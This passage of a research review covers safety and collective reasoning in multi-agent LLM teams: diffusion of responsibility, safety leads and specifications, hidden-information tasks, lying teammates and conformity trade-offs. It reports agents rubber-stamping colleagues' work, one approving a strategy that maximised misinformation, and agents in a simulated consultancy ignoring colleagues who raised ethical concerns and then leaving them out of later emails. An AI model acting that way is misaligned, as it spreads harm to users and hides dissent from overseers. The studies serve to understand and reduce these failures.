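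Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help. The evidence is good for the sepsis task but weak for the recommender, where the same adjustment only reduced the gap from 12 points to 10. The behaviours were observed rather than randomly assigned, and the model that recorded them had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every finding with a quotation.

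Mutual critique did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They tested each arrangement with ordinary instructions and with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. An earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. Its reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, an agent approved a colleague's strategy that maximised misinformation, even though the agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

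Shen and colleagues also simulated a consultancy in which agents communicated by email. Agents working on narrow assignments ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then left those colleagues out of later emails. Excluding dissenters in this way can make a group look more united without changing anyone's mind.

Srinivasan and colleagues had more success when they changed who was responsible. In some teams, one coder became the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. In others, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The table gives the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

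| | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable, but it closed only about two thirds of the gap on the recommender task, where the lead alone made no clear difference. On the sepsis task, more testing and fixing accounted for about three quarters of the lead's benefit but almost none of the specification's. The specification probably helped by making coders more cautious within their own parts. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap.

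### Groups whose members hold different facts

Agents that divide up a task often end up with different evidence. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option by majority in about 85% of cases, while groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

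The failure could occur because agents don't share what they know or because others don't believe it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, distinguished these causes on 18 similar tasks. Ordinary groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time. When each agent had to disclose everything it knew in the first round, accuracy rose to 92.6%. These agents failed mainly because they didn't share what they knew, and they used the facts well once someone stated them.

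Sharing everything is impractical when agents hold a lot of information. In a lighter procedure, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong in each of two rounds. The agents then summed up the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0%. Appointing a dissenter was less reliable. On three tasks, one adversarial agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

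More discussion did not solve the problem either. GPT-4.1's accuracy on those three tasks peaked at 23% after 15 rounds and fell to 13% after 20.

### The trade-off between suspicion and openness

A group that needs one member's private facts has to be willing to believe that member, who may be mistaken or lying. In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy held at about 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

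Anthropic argues that making agents more suspicious would protect them from a lying teammate but lead them to dismiss a teammate who alone has the decisive fact, and that making them more open would do the reverse. It infers this from two experiments, neither of which varied how suspicious the agents were. Mythos 5 did best in both, so resistance to liars and openness to a lone teammate can improve together.

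The 23-model study, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested six ways of making models resist unanimous wrong peers, and tried each with unanimous correct peers too. With the strongest method from earlier research, the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept when peers were wrong rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers that they corrected when peers were right fell by 15.3 points.

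Basta and colleagues use a measure from signal detection theory that separates good judgement from a general readiness to yield. If H is the share of valid corrections an agent accepts and F the share of misleading challenges it accepts, its discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An agent that yields equally often to both has a d′ of zero, whether it yields always or hardly ever.

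The formula gives a d′ of 0.39 for Tan and colleagues' Llama model before training (H = 98.7%, F = 96.7%) and 0.44 after training to resist (H = 14.4%, F = 6.6%). The training made the model far less likely to change its answer but barely improved its discrimination. Training it both to resist and to accept corrections raised d′ to 0.62. Instructions seem to have the same limitation. When Basta and colleagues told seven models to change an answer only on evidence they could check, discrimination improved in just one.

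Working through the question before answering was the only method in the 23-model study that sometimes avoided the trade-off between resisting wrong peers and accepting correct ones. On MMLU subjects where the models could usually derive the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and acceptance by 9.6. A derivation gives an agent something to check its peers' answers against, which an instruction to be firm does not. The trade-off returned on harder science questions and factual recall, where the models could not reliably derive the answer.

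Agents that cannot check a claim may still be able to judge its source. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that stubborn agents are harder to manipulate but also exchange opinions less effectively. It proposes that agents give less weight to peers that prove unreliable. This made manipulation much less successful, and the agents still cooperated well. The method requires a record of each peer's reliability, which an agent does not have when it meets a peer for the first time.
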